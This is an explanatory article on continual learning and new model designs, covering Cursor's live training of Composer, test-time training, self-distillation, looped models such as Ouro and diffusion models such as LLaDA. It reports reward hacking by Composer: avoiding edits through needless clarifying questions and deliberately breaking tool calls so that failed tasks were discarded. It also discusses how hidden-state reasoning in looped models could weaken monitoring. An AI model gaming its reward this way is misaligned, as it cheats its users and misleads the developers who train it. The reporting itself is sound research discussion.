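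4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, on its own benchmarks.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. The short cycle keeps training on-policy or nearly so, meaning the data comes from a model almost the same as the one being trained. Cursor also avoids having to simulate its users, which is much harder than simulating the computer on which an agent runs commands.

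This partly addresses what Patel considers the main weakness of current training, which is learning from events that nobody can replay. A user normally reacts to one version of an edit, so the program lacks the group of scored attempts at the same request that GRPO requires. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and training needs large batches to make progress. Cursor can collect such batches because it has very many users.

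The company tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares groups of users who receive different versions.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users sending a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but the post gives no starting values, sample sizes or margins of error. The first two are also close to what the training rewards. A model that edits only when confident could raise the share of edits that stay in the code while doing less of the work.

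At one point, Composer learned to edit less. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Some questions are useful, but the reward did nothing to limit them, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

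Composer also learned to make broken tool calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding examples that contained them. Suppose a success earns a reward of +1 and a failure −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a discarded example counts as 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users complain when a model fails at a task. This helps with failures that users notice, but gives less protection against code that works today and causes trouble a year later, since most feedback currently arrives within an hour. The team expects longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

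Composer's live training does not teach it any particular user's job, because everyone on the same checkpoint shares one model and each customer's corrections are averaged with those of very many others. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations or types of work, but reports no results.

Results from smaller groups of users would be noisier. If 80% of edits stay in the code at baseline, a standard test needs about 7,500 edits in each group to reliably detect a relative improvement of 2.28%. A large company could supply that many, but a single programmer would take much longer. Learning one person's job probably requires a signal with more information per example, such as the text-based hints that Cursor later added in Composer 2.5.

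### TTT-E2E: training on the text being read

A model can also learn from a user's documents without any reward, by predicting each next token as it did in pretraining. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses this training to replace part of the model's short-term memory.

In a standard language model with full attention, each new token draws on every earlier token in the context. This gives almost perfect recall, but the computation per token grows with the length of the text. TTT-E2E uses sliding-window attention instead, so each token attends to only the last 8,000 or so tokens. The model has to store anything older in its weights.

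It does this in an inner loop, which runs while the model reads. After every 1,000 tokens, the program measures how well the model predicted them and takes one training step:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · (average gradient of the prediction error on batch i)

Wᵢ₋₁ stands for the changeable weights before the step, and η sets the step size. The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the step moves the weights the opposite way. Reading 128,000 tokens takes 128 steps. Only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each has a fixed layer beside it to preserve what the network learned in pretraining.

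Ordinary pretraining does not prepare a model for this. Suppose one set of starting weights gives an error of 3.00 that barely improves as the model updates itself, while another starts at 3.05 and soon falls to 2.80. Ordinary pretraining would favor the first set because its starting error is lower. An outer loop during training corrects this. It treats each training document as if a user had supplied it, runs the inner loop over it, and measures the average error along the way. It then adjusts the starting weights W₀ to reduce that error. This requires calculating how a change in W₀ would alter all the later updates, which is known as taking gradients of gradients.

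The outer loop makes a large difference. In a toy model with no attention, inner-loop updates from ordinary starting weights helped only slightly. With starting weights from the outer loop, the model predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

Tandon and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 125 million to 3 billion weights. The largest was trained on 164 billion tokens and then on books of up to 128,000 tokens. At every length tested, its average prediction error was lower than that of a full-attention model of the same size. On texts of 8,000 tokens, the 760-million-weight model had an error of 2.805, compared with 2.827 for full attention, so it gave the correct token about 2% more probability. With the updates switched off, its error was 2.825, so nearly all the gain came from the updates.

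Most of TTT-E2E's lead over full attention comes from the early part of each document, and some appears before the first update, so the lead does not show that TTT-E2E uses distant text better. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can be specialized for the opening of a text because later updates will adapt them to the rest. Near the end of the context, the two models perform almost equally. That is still a good result, because TTT-E2E's compute per token stays constant as the context grows. It processed a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast as the full-attention model on an Nvidia H100.

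However, the method loses exact details. In a "needle in a haystack" test, the model has to find a short string, here a passkey, hidden in a long, unrelated text. The table shows how often the 3-billion-weight models found it.

| Length of text (tokens) | Share inside the 8,000-token window | Full attention | Sliding window alone | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
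| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 99% | 7% | 6% |

TTT-E2E's success rate closely follows the share of the text that is still in its window, so the weight updates contribute almost nothing to this kind of recall. They compress the text and leave out details that don't help with prediction. An assistant with this memory might pick up the style and subject of a company's documents but forget an account number, so it would also need a searchable record.

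Its learning is also temporary. In the experiments, every document started from the same W₀. A developer could save the updated layers for each user. For the 760-million-weight model, that would mean storing 88 million numbers per person. Tandon and colleagues did not test whether this memory would hold up over months, and they did not apply instruction training or reinforcement learning to their models.

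It is also uncertain how well TTT-E2E would work at larger scale. Its lead over full attention shrank as models grew to about 760 million weights. Beyond that size the lead was roughly stable, with a slight decline that the team expects to disappear in larger models. Training was 3.4 times slower than with full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most pretraining. Starting from an existing pretrained model might avoid most of the extra training time, but the team left that for later work.

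### SEAL and Nested Learning

SEAL, a 2025 method from MIT, has a model write its own training material. After reading a passage, the model writes out facts and implications that follow from it, and SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model on this text. If the copy then answers questions about the passage better, reinforcement learning rewards the model for the text it wrote. SEAL helps a model absorb new text, but in experiments the model gradually forgot earlier passages as updates accumulated.

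Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, divides a network into parts that update at different speeds. Fast parts handle the immediate context, slower ones store more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. According to IBM, Google reported that a prototype called Hope predicted text better than a standard model and outperformed an earlier form of test-time training on needle-in-a-haystack tests. Goodhart thinks the design could reduce interference between old and new learning, but says the results do not solve the problem of forgetting.

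### Evidence that on-policy training forgets less

The training method may matter as much as the architecture. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. Among models with the same score on the new task, those trained with GRPO kept their old abilities almost intact, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal.

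Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. They tested this with a small network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. If the digit was a 4, for example, any even digit counted as a correct answer.

| Network | Probability of "4" | Probability of "0" | Probability of odd digits | KL divergence from original |
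|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After rewarding any even answer | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| After fine-tuning on the label "0" | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 3.34 |

Both trained networks are right 99% of the time, but the second has changed far more. In the real experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much a network forgot about pictures of clothing. For the language models, it explained 71%.

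Forgetting depended on how far training moved the network's answers, whether or not the training used reinforcement learning. When the team fine-tuned the small network on the correct labels closest to its existing answers, it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers from a network that had been through reinforcement learning caused as little forgetting as reinforcement learning did.

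This suggests a way to learn from demonstrations, for which there may be no reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which a model that sees an expert's answer teaches the same model without that answer, much as SDPO does with error messages. On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 42% of problems alone and all of them when it saw the demonstrations. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations.

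The team then trained one model on tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn. With SDFT, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training moved on.

SDFT also taught the model new facts. The team used articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct on indirect questions |
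|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Original model, given the right article | 91% | 100% |

The last row supports using the context window, since giving the model the right article worked best. SDFT does almost as well and doesn't require finding the article first.

It takes about 2.5 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. With a 3-billion-weight model, it did worse than fine-tuning because the model was too weak to learn from the demonstrations in its context. It beat fine-tuning by four points with 7 billion weights and by seven with 14 billion. Models trained this way still lost some of their earlier abilities. Hübotter and colleagues similarly found that SDPO caused less forgetting than fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers.

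In later theoretical work, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) argues that self-distillation makes local changes, while supervised fine-tuning overwrites old solution paths that conflict with new ones. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT still pulls the student all the way to the teacher at each position, and proposes a more limited target.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning still forgets

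In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier tests were too easy because the models might have seen similar material in pretraining. So they trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on five recent tasks involving images, one after another. The tasks covered medicine, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts.

| Training method | Average just after learning each task | Average at the end | Drop (points) |
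|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| CPO, the team's method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it still caused a lot. The averages include the last task, which the model had no time to forget, so the average drop on the other four tasks was a quarter larger than reported. At the end of GRPO training, the model scored 15.3% on navigation, down from 20.8% before training. GRPO also lowered its average on a separate set of general benchmarks from 59.5% to 53.1%.

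Luo and colleagues dispute the explanation in *RL's Razor*. They argue that the divergence on a new task predicts forgetting only if the new and old tasks are similar, and that developers should measure how far the model has moved on the old tasks. They prove that the drop in average reward on an old task is at most

B · √(H · D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. With B = 1 and D = 0.0002, the limit is 0.10 for answers of 100 tokens but 0.32 for answers of 1,000, so the guarantee is weak for long reasoning.

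Their method, CPO, does not need the old data. It records which weights changed most during each task and penalises later changes to them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights left the final average at 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. The team also says the usual KL penalty does not reliably reduce forgetting. In the table, the penalty did reduce forgetting, though the model learned slightly less.

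Results in robotics are more hopeful. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained large models to control a simulated robot arm from camera images and instructions. They used GRPO with LoRA on a series of tasks, without special measures against forgetting. Across three sets of tasks, performance on earlier tasks never fell by more than 1 point on average, and in one set it improved. To find out why, the team removed one component of the method at a time.

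| Setup | Average success at the end | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained model, GRPO and LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 29.9% | 78.7 |
| Small model with 12 million weights | 13.1% | 11.4 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 |

Reinforcement learning alone was therefore not enough. Without LoRA, a few layers changed drastically, which probably overwrote earlier skills. Hu and colleagues explain that the model could still learn with LoRA because the 50,000 attempts supplied at most 1 bit each, or 50,000 bits in total, and the LoRA matrices had about 100 million weights to store them. Reinforcement learning can work with small changes because it supplies so little information, which Ord sees as a weakness.

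In all these studies, on-policy training caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The studies differ on whether it caused little enough, which seems to depend on the tasks and on which weights can change. Tasks that involve moving objects with the same robot arm are more alike than medical questions and navigation. Cursor's live training adjusts all the weights, but its users keep bringing programming tasks, so old and new data stay similar. Learning a different profession every month would be a harder test, and none of these experiments lasted nearly as long as a career.

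Richard Sutton thinks better versions of current methods will not be enough. He left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's company, in July 2026 to start Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and wants an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Deep-learning systems often forget when they train on a changing stream of data, which supports his criticism. It is unknown whether Oak Lab's approach will do better.

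### Testing a model that keeps changing

Even a reliable method of continual learning would create a problem for testing. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk first given at a 2025 conference on the subject, warns that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single fixed model. At a rate of one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could replace its model 67 times during a two-week safety evaluation, so the results would describe an outdated version.

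Cursor runs automatic tests before each release, which catch sudden failures more easily than slow decline. If each update lowered some ability by 0.1 points, the drop from any one update would probably be too small to detect, but after 100 updates, or about three weeks, the loss would be 10 points. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version, as well as with the previous one, would reveal the decline if the tests covered that ability.

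Models that learned separately from each user would be even harder to check. A developer with a million customers would have a million versions, many trained on private data that its staff may not be allowed to read. A fault in one version might never appear in the others, and a user could train a model to resume behaviour that the developer had removed before release. The developer could limit the risk by keeping the shared weights fixed and confining each user's changes to a small LoRA module, which it could test automatically and delete if something went wrong.

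## Ouro and LLaDA: looped and diffusion models

Looped and diffusion models change how a transformer works out each token, whereas TTT-E2E changes how it stores a long text. These two designs alter the model rather than the training signal, so developers can still use reinforcement learning afterwards, although it is harder to apply.

A standard transformer turns each token in the context into a hidden state, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms the result. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the model writes from left to right, one token at a time. It runs the same number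 of layers for every token, whether that token is a comma or the answer to a hard sum.

A reasoning model gets more computation by writing more tokens, while a looped model gets it by running the same layers several times before choosing a token. A diffusion model fills in many positions at once, in any order.

### Ouro: one stack of layers, run four times

Researchers have repeated layers since at least the Universal Transformer of 2018. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) looped a four-layer language model up to 12 times and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the total depth. On basic reasoning tasks, looping layers helped slightly more than adding new ones to reach the same depth. Huginn, a 2025 model with 3.5 billion weights, runs its shared layers 32 times.

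Coconut feeds the last layer's hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a generated token. The model can take several reasoning steps without producing text, but each step takes up a position in the sequence, whereas a looped model does its extra computation within a single position.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) scaled up looping in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, a project led from the Chinese company ByteDance. Their smaller Ouro model has 24 layers and 1.4 billion weights, and the larger has 48 layers and 2.6 billion. Both run the whole stack of layers four times for each token.

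We can estimate the compute this requires from the number of weights in a layer. A transformer layer has about 12d² weights, where d is the length of the hidden state. For Ouro, d is 2,048, so a layer has about 50 million weights. Running the layer takes about two operations per weight.

| Design | Weights in the layers | Layer runs per token | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, run once | 1.2 billion | 24 | 2.4 billion |
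| 24 layers, run four times (Ouro 1.4B) | 1.2 billion | 96 | 9.7 billion |
| 96 different layers, run once | 4.8 billion | 96 | 9.7 billion |

Looping saves memory for weights but doesn't reduce computation. It can use more memory for the context, because each loop produces its own record of earlier tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro needs all four records while it reads the prompt, but can use just the last loop's record while it writes. Dropping the other three during writing barely changed the smaller model's score on school mathematics and lowered its score on MATH-500 from 82.4% to 80.4%.

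Easy tokens may not need four loops, so Ouro has a gate that estimates after each loop whether to stop. If the gate gives stopping probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the cumulative chance of stopping is 10%, 37% and 75%. With a threshold of 50%, the model stops after the third loop. On MMLU, the smaller model scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops and 67% with all four.

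Running Ouro for more loops than it was trained to use did not help. Its MMLU score rose from 41.2% after one loop to 67.5% after four, then fell to 64.5% after eight, so users cannot simply add loops for harder questions. Training with many loops is also difficult. Zhu and colleagues started with eight, but the training error was unstable, and they switched to four after 3 trillion tokens.

### Using facts better without storing more

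Zhu and colleagues investigated what looping improves by training small models on invented biographies and measuring how much the models memorised. Models with and without loops both stored about 2 bits per weight, so looping does not let a model hold more facts.

It does help the model combine them. In another test, small models had to work out nested arithmetic expressions in one step, without writing anything down. The table gives their accuracy by expression length.

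| Model | Layer runs | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, run once | 3 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, run four times | 12 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 12 different layers, run once | 12 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

The last two models use the same amount of computation, but the looped one did much better on the longest expressions with a quarter of the layers. The researchers suggest that a looped model learns a procedure once and reuses it, while a standard model has to learn it separately at several depths. Looping therefore favours tasks that repeat one operation many times, such as nested arithmetic, which are less common in ordinary text.

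### Ouro's comparison models

Zhu and colleagues say that Ouro matches standard models two to three times its size. These are the scores before reasoning training.

| Benchmark | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 48.6% | 51.4% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 71.0% | 71.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
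| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.9% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| MATH-500 | 82.4% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 84.8% |

The team did not match the training compute of the models it compared. Ouro needs more computation per token than a 4-billion-weight model, but it trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, while Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion. The smaller Ouro model took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train and Qwen3 4B took 9 × 10²³, assuming six operations per weight per token and counting Ouro's early stage with eight loops. The smaller Ouro model used about three times as much compute as Google's Gemma 3 4B, which trained on 4 trillion tokens.

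The training data also differed. Ouro's last pretraining stage included many questions with worked solutions, which could explain much of its lead on MATH-500. Zhu and colleagues report that the smaller Ouro model trained to reason scored 65.0% on AIME 2024, but Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 50.8% in *Loop the Loopies!*. They were presenting a competing model, but their figure for the larger Ouro, 62.5%, was close to the 64.7% that Zhu and colleagues reported.

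### What a loop is worth at equal compute

A controlled test has to give both designs the same text and the same computation. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models this way. Every model ran 20 layers per token, but some reused a shared block two, four or eight times. The results fit a formula for the number of weights the model is effectively worth:

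effective weights = weights used once + r^0.46 × looped weights

Here r is the number of loops. The exponent would be 1 if looped layers were as good as new ones, and 0 if repeating them achieved nothing.

A model with 200 million weights that run once and 200 million that run four times performs like a standard model with 200 + 1.89 × 200 = 578 million weights, since 4^0.46 is 1.89. But it uses as much compute as a standard model with 200 + 4 × 200 = 1,000 million. A looped model therefore predicts better than a standard model of the same size but worse than one with the same compute. In a run with 20 times the compute of the biggest models in the main experiment, the looped model's prediction error was still 0.061 higher than the standard model's, which means it assigned about 6% less probability to the correct token.

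The exponent rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues added parallel paths that carry information between loops, and fell to 0.38 when they used a common shortcut that trains only the last few loops. They measured prediction error, which depends a lot on factual recall. They also cite earlier comparisons at equal compute in which looped models did worse than standard models on prediction and knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning.

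Larger models often use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*, found that looped models scaled better than a standard model only when they used experts. They attribute this to the router's ability to choose different experts on each pass, so a repeated layer does not have to repeat the same calculation.

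*Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) reports that routers often pick the same experts on every loop, so it gives each loop its own router. At nearly equal compute, a 700-million-weight model did best with five loops, which raised its average benchmark accuracy from 38.8% to 39.5%. With nine loops, the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-weight model rose from 42.4% to 47.7%, but the looped model had far more compute. The two gains are not directly comparable because the models also differ in size, but the contrast shows why claims about looping should state the compute used.

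Gao and colleagues compared models at equal training time instead of equal numbers of operations. Their model, Loopie, has 20 billion weights, of which about 2 billion are active for each token, and runs each layer twice before moving to the next. Because it has fewer layers to store, it uses less memory during training and can process larger batches, which makes fuller use of the processors. The team used this gain to make the model wider. Loopie performs about 42% more operations per token than a standard 30-billion-weight model, yet each training step takes about as long. It trailed the standard model at first, overtook it after about 600 billion tokens and was still ahead at 800 billion.

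Time is a reasonable measure for a company that pays by the hour, but the result then depends on the particular processors and software, and a better-optimised standard model could regain the lead. Gao and colleagues also found that going from one loop to two brought the largest benefit relative to adding layers, and they stopped at two. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model trained on 28 trillion tokens, also runs its layers twice.

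### Reinforcement learning on looped models

Zhu and colleagues tried RLVR on Ouro after supervised fine-tuning and gained almost nothing. One problem was that the software for generating rollouts quickly requires every token to take the same path through the model, while Ouro can stop early. When the team generated text with four loops but calculated the error at an earlier one, the training no longer matched how the model had generated the text. Fixing the number of loops at four removed this mismatch but still brought no improvement. The team suspects that such small models had little left to gain after so much fine-tuning.

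Loopie always runs each layer twice, which avoids the mismatch. Gao and colleagues trained it with RLVR on mathematics until its scores levelled off, then on code. It then scored 92.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 90.1% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. But before reinforcement learning, Loopie had also had supervised training on 2 trillion tokens of instructions, reasoning and code, so its score does not show how much looping or RLVR contributed.

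### Reasoning in hidden states

A model's written reasoning may not fully explain how it reached its answer, but it has helped investigators understand what misbehaving agents were doing. Reasoning in a hidden state is harder to follow because the state is thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning.

Zhu and colleagues see an advantage in Ouro because its output layer can turn the hidden state after any loop into a provisional answer. On 1,000 pairs of questions that might or might not mean the same thing, the answer after two loops matched the answer after four in only 361 cases. This is good evidence that the later loops help determine the answer, but it does not show why the answer changed.

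The issue drew wide attention in September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping. The Information also reported that the use is limited and that Astra's written reasoning should stay readable, according to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026). Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research, said he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He worried that OpenAI could later increase the looping until monitoring failed.

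华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese article on the dispute, includes a reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He said the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By that limit, a stack as deep as GPT-4's could run twice, but not four times.

OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka argues in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) that looping is probably not why Astra's written reasoning is shorter, since a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and needs less space to correct them. Outsiders cannot tell whether he is right without knowing the architecture.

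### LLaDA: filling in masked text

A diffusion language model learns to restore text from which a program has removed some tokens. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, the best-known example. For each training text of L tokens, the program picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a mask with probability t. The model sees what remains, on both sides of every gap, and predicts the missing tokens. The error is

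loss = −(1 / (t · L)) · Σ ln p(correct token | masked text)

where the sum covers only the masked positions. Dividing by t keeps lightly masked texts from counting too little. In a text of 10 tokens, t = 0.2 masks two on average, and each counts five times as much as it otherwise would. With t = 0.8, eight tokens are masked, and each counts 1.25 times. Both cases add up to the same total weight.

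The model starts an answer with nothing but masks. *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) explains that the model predicts every position at each pass, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and masks the rest again. If it writes a 100-token answer in 20 passes, it has kept 5 tokens after the first pass, 10 after the second and so on. A standard model would need 100 passes.

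Fewer passes do not necessarily mean less computation. In the simplest form of diffusion, each pass processes all 100 positions, so 20 passes process 2,000, while a standard model can store its earlier computations and process one new position at a time. Diffusion reduces waiting time because a graphics processor handles many positions in parallel.

Filling in several tokens at once can also produce combinations that do not fit together. For example, a two-word gap might be equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". If the model fills in both words in the same pass, it picks each one independently, so half the time it will write "New Angeles" or "Los York". Using more passes reduces these errors but slows generation.

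The 8-billion-weight LLaDA did about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B on 15 standard tasks, according to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025). LLaDA also did better than GPT-4 at completing a poem in reverse order, which standard models often struggle with because they learn text in only one direction. By December 2025, *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had scaled the method to 100 billion weights, far more than Ouro or Loopie but still well below the largest standard models.

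### Learning more from repeated text

The strongest argument for diffusion may be that it learns more from repeated text, which matters as human text runs short. A standard model predicts each token from those before it, so its task is the same every time a sentence is repeated. A diffusion model predicts masked tokens, and its task changes almost every time because there are 1,023 ways to mask a sentence of 10 tokens.

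*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared 100 diffusion models with 100 standard ones, varying the model size, the amount of text and the number of times the text was repeated. Standard models did better with little compute, but diffusion models overtook them once compute passed a threshold that depended on how much text was available.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same crossover. At the largest scale tested, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion weights overtook a standard model trained with matched settings. The diffusion model was trained on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, repeated about 150 times for a total of about 1.5 trillion tokens. In another run, a model with 1 billion weights was trained on only 1 billion unique tokens and still scored over 56% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion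 test, and over 33% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

This is useful when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, but it is less clear that it would help a developer with trillions of tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, and 150 passes through that would be almost 5,000 trillion. Ni and colleagues report that the crossover comes earlier for larger models but later with more or better text, so we can't use their figure for Python to predict the crossover for a model like V4-Pro. Training on a specialised field with little written material seems a more realistic use.

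Other researchers doubt that diffusion itself causes the advantage. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of it to the random removal of tokens, which makes memorising harder. It reports that standard models can match or outperform diffusion models when developers add similar randomness and weight decay. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to a standard model helped but did not close the gap.

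The disagreement may come down to tuning. Kim and colleagues found the usual weight decay far too weak for training on repeated text, so a diffusion model that beats a standard model with default settings has beaten a poorly tuned one. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) adds that even if diffusion beats simple ways of hiding information during training, nobody has shown that it is the best way.

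### Reinforcement learning for diffusion models

GRPO requires the probability that the model assigned to each attempt. For a standard model, this is the product of its next-token probabilities, and one pass over the finished text gives all of them. A diffusion model has no such product because it can produce the same text by filling in the tokens in many different orders (40,320 for eight tokens revealed one at a time), and the probability of the text depends on all of them.

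Early methods approximated the true probability. One treated the tokens as if they were independent, and another used a lower bound that is easier to calculate. Training then improves a substitute for the real objective, which may push the model in a slightly wrong direction.

*Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) treats every pass as an action. It is easy to calculate the probability the model gives to the tokens it fills in during one pass, so the method never needs the probability of the whole text. But writing an answer takes hundreds of passes, and training on each one would mean running the model again. For eight attempts of 256 passes, that is 2,048 runs, compared with 8 for a standard model. The method therefore trains only on the passes where the model was least certain.

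They also use a feature of diffusion to improve credit assignment. At any point, the model can fill all the remaining gaps at once, and the checker can score this rough answer. The advantage of a pass is

advantage = reward of the finished answer − reward of the rough answer before that pass

A pass gets +1 if the rough answer was wrong and the finished one is right, and −1 if the reverse is true. If the rough answer was already right and stays right, later passes get 0 because there was nothing left to correct. The estimate is poor early on, when most of the text is still missing, and improves as the model fills in the gaps.

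The method did better than earlier reinforcement learning methods for diffusion models on nearly all the coding, logic and mathematics tests the team used. The team tested it on LLaDA and Dream, which have 8 billion and 7 billion weights. For each test, the team's summary chart shows the better of two versions at the best answer length, so the lead may look larger than a developer would see with one fixed setup. The results compare only diffusion methods, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning can improve a diffusion model as much as a standard one.

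### Yann LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks the field should move away from predicting text altogether. He argues that text contains only a small part of what people and animals learn by watching and acting in the physical world. He also thinks it is wasteful to make a model predict every detail. He prefers world models that predict in an abstract form, leaving out what cannot be known, and use those predictions to plan.

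Ouro and LLaDA both still learn by predicting tokens of text, so they don't test LeCun's idea. Ouro's success at nested arithmetic does fit the view that a model can reason well without putting each step into words. A world model that beat a text predictor on language tasks after the same amount of training would be better evidence for LeCun's idea.
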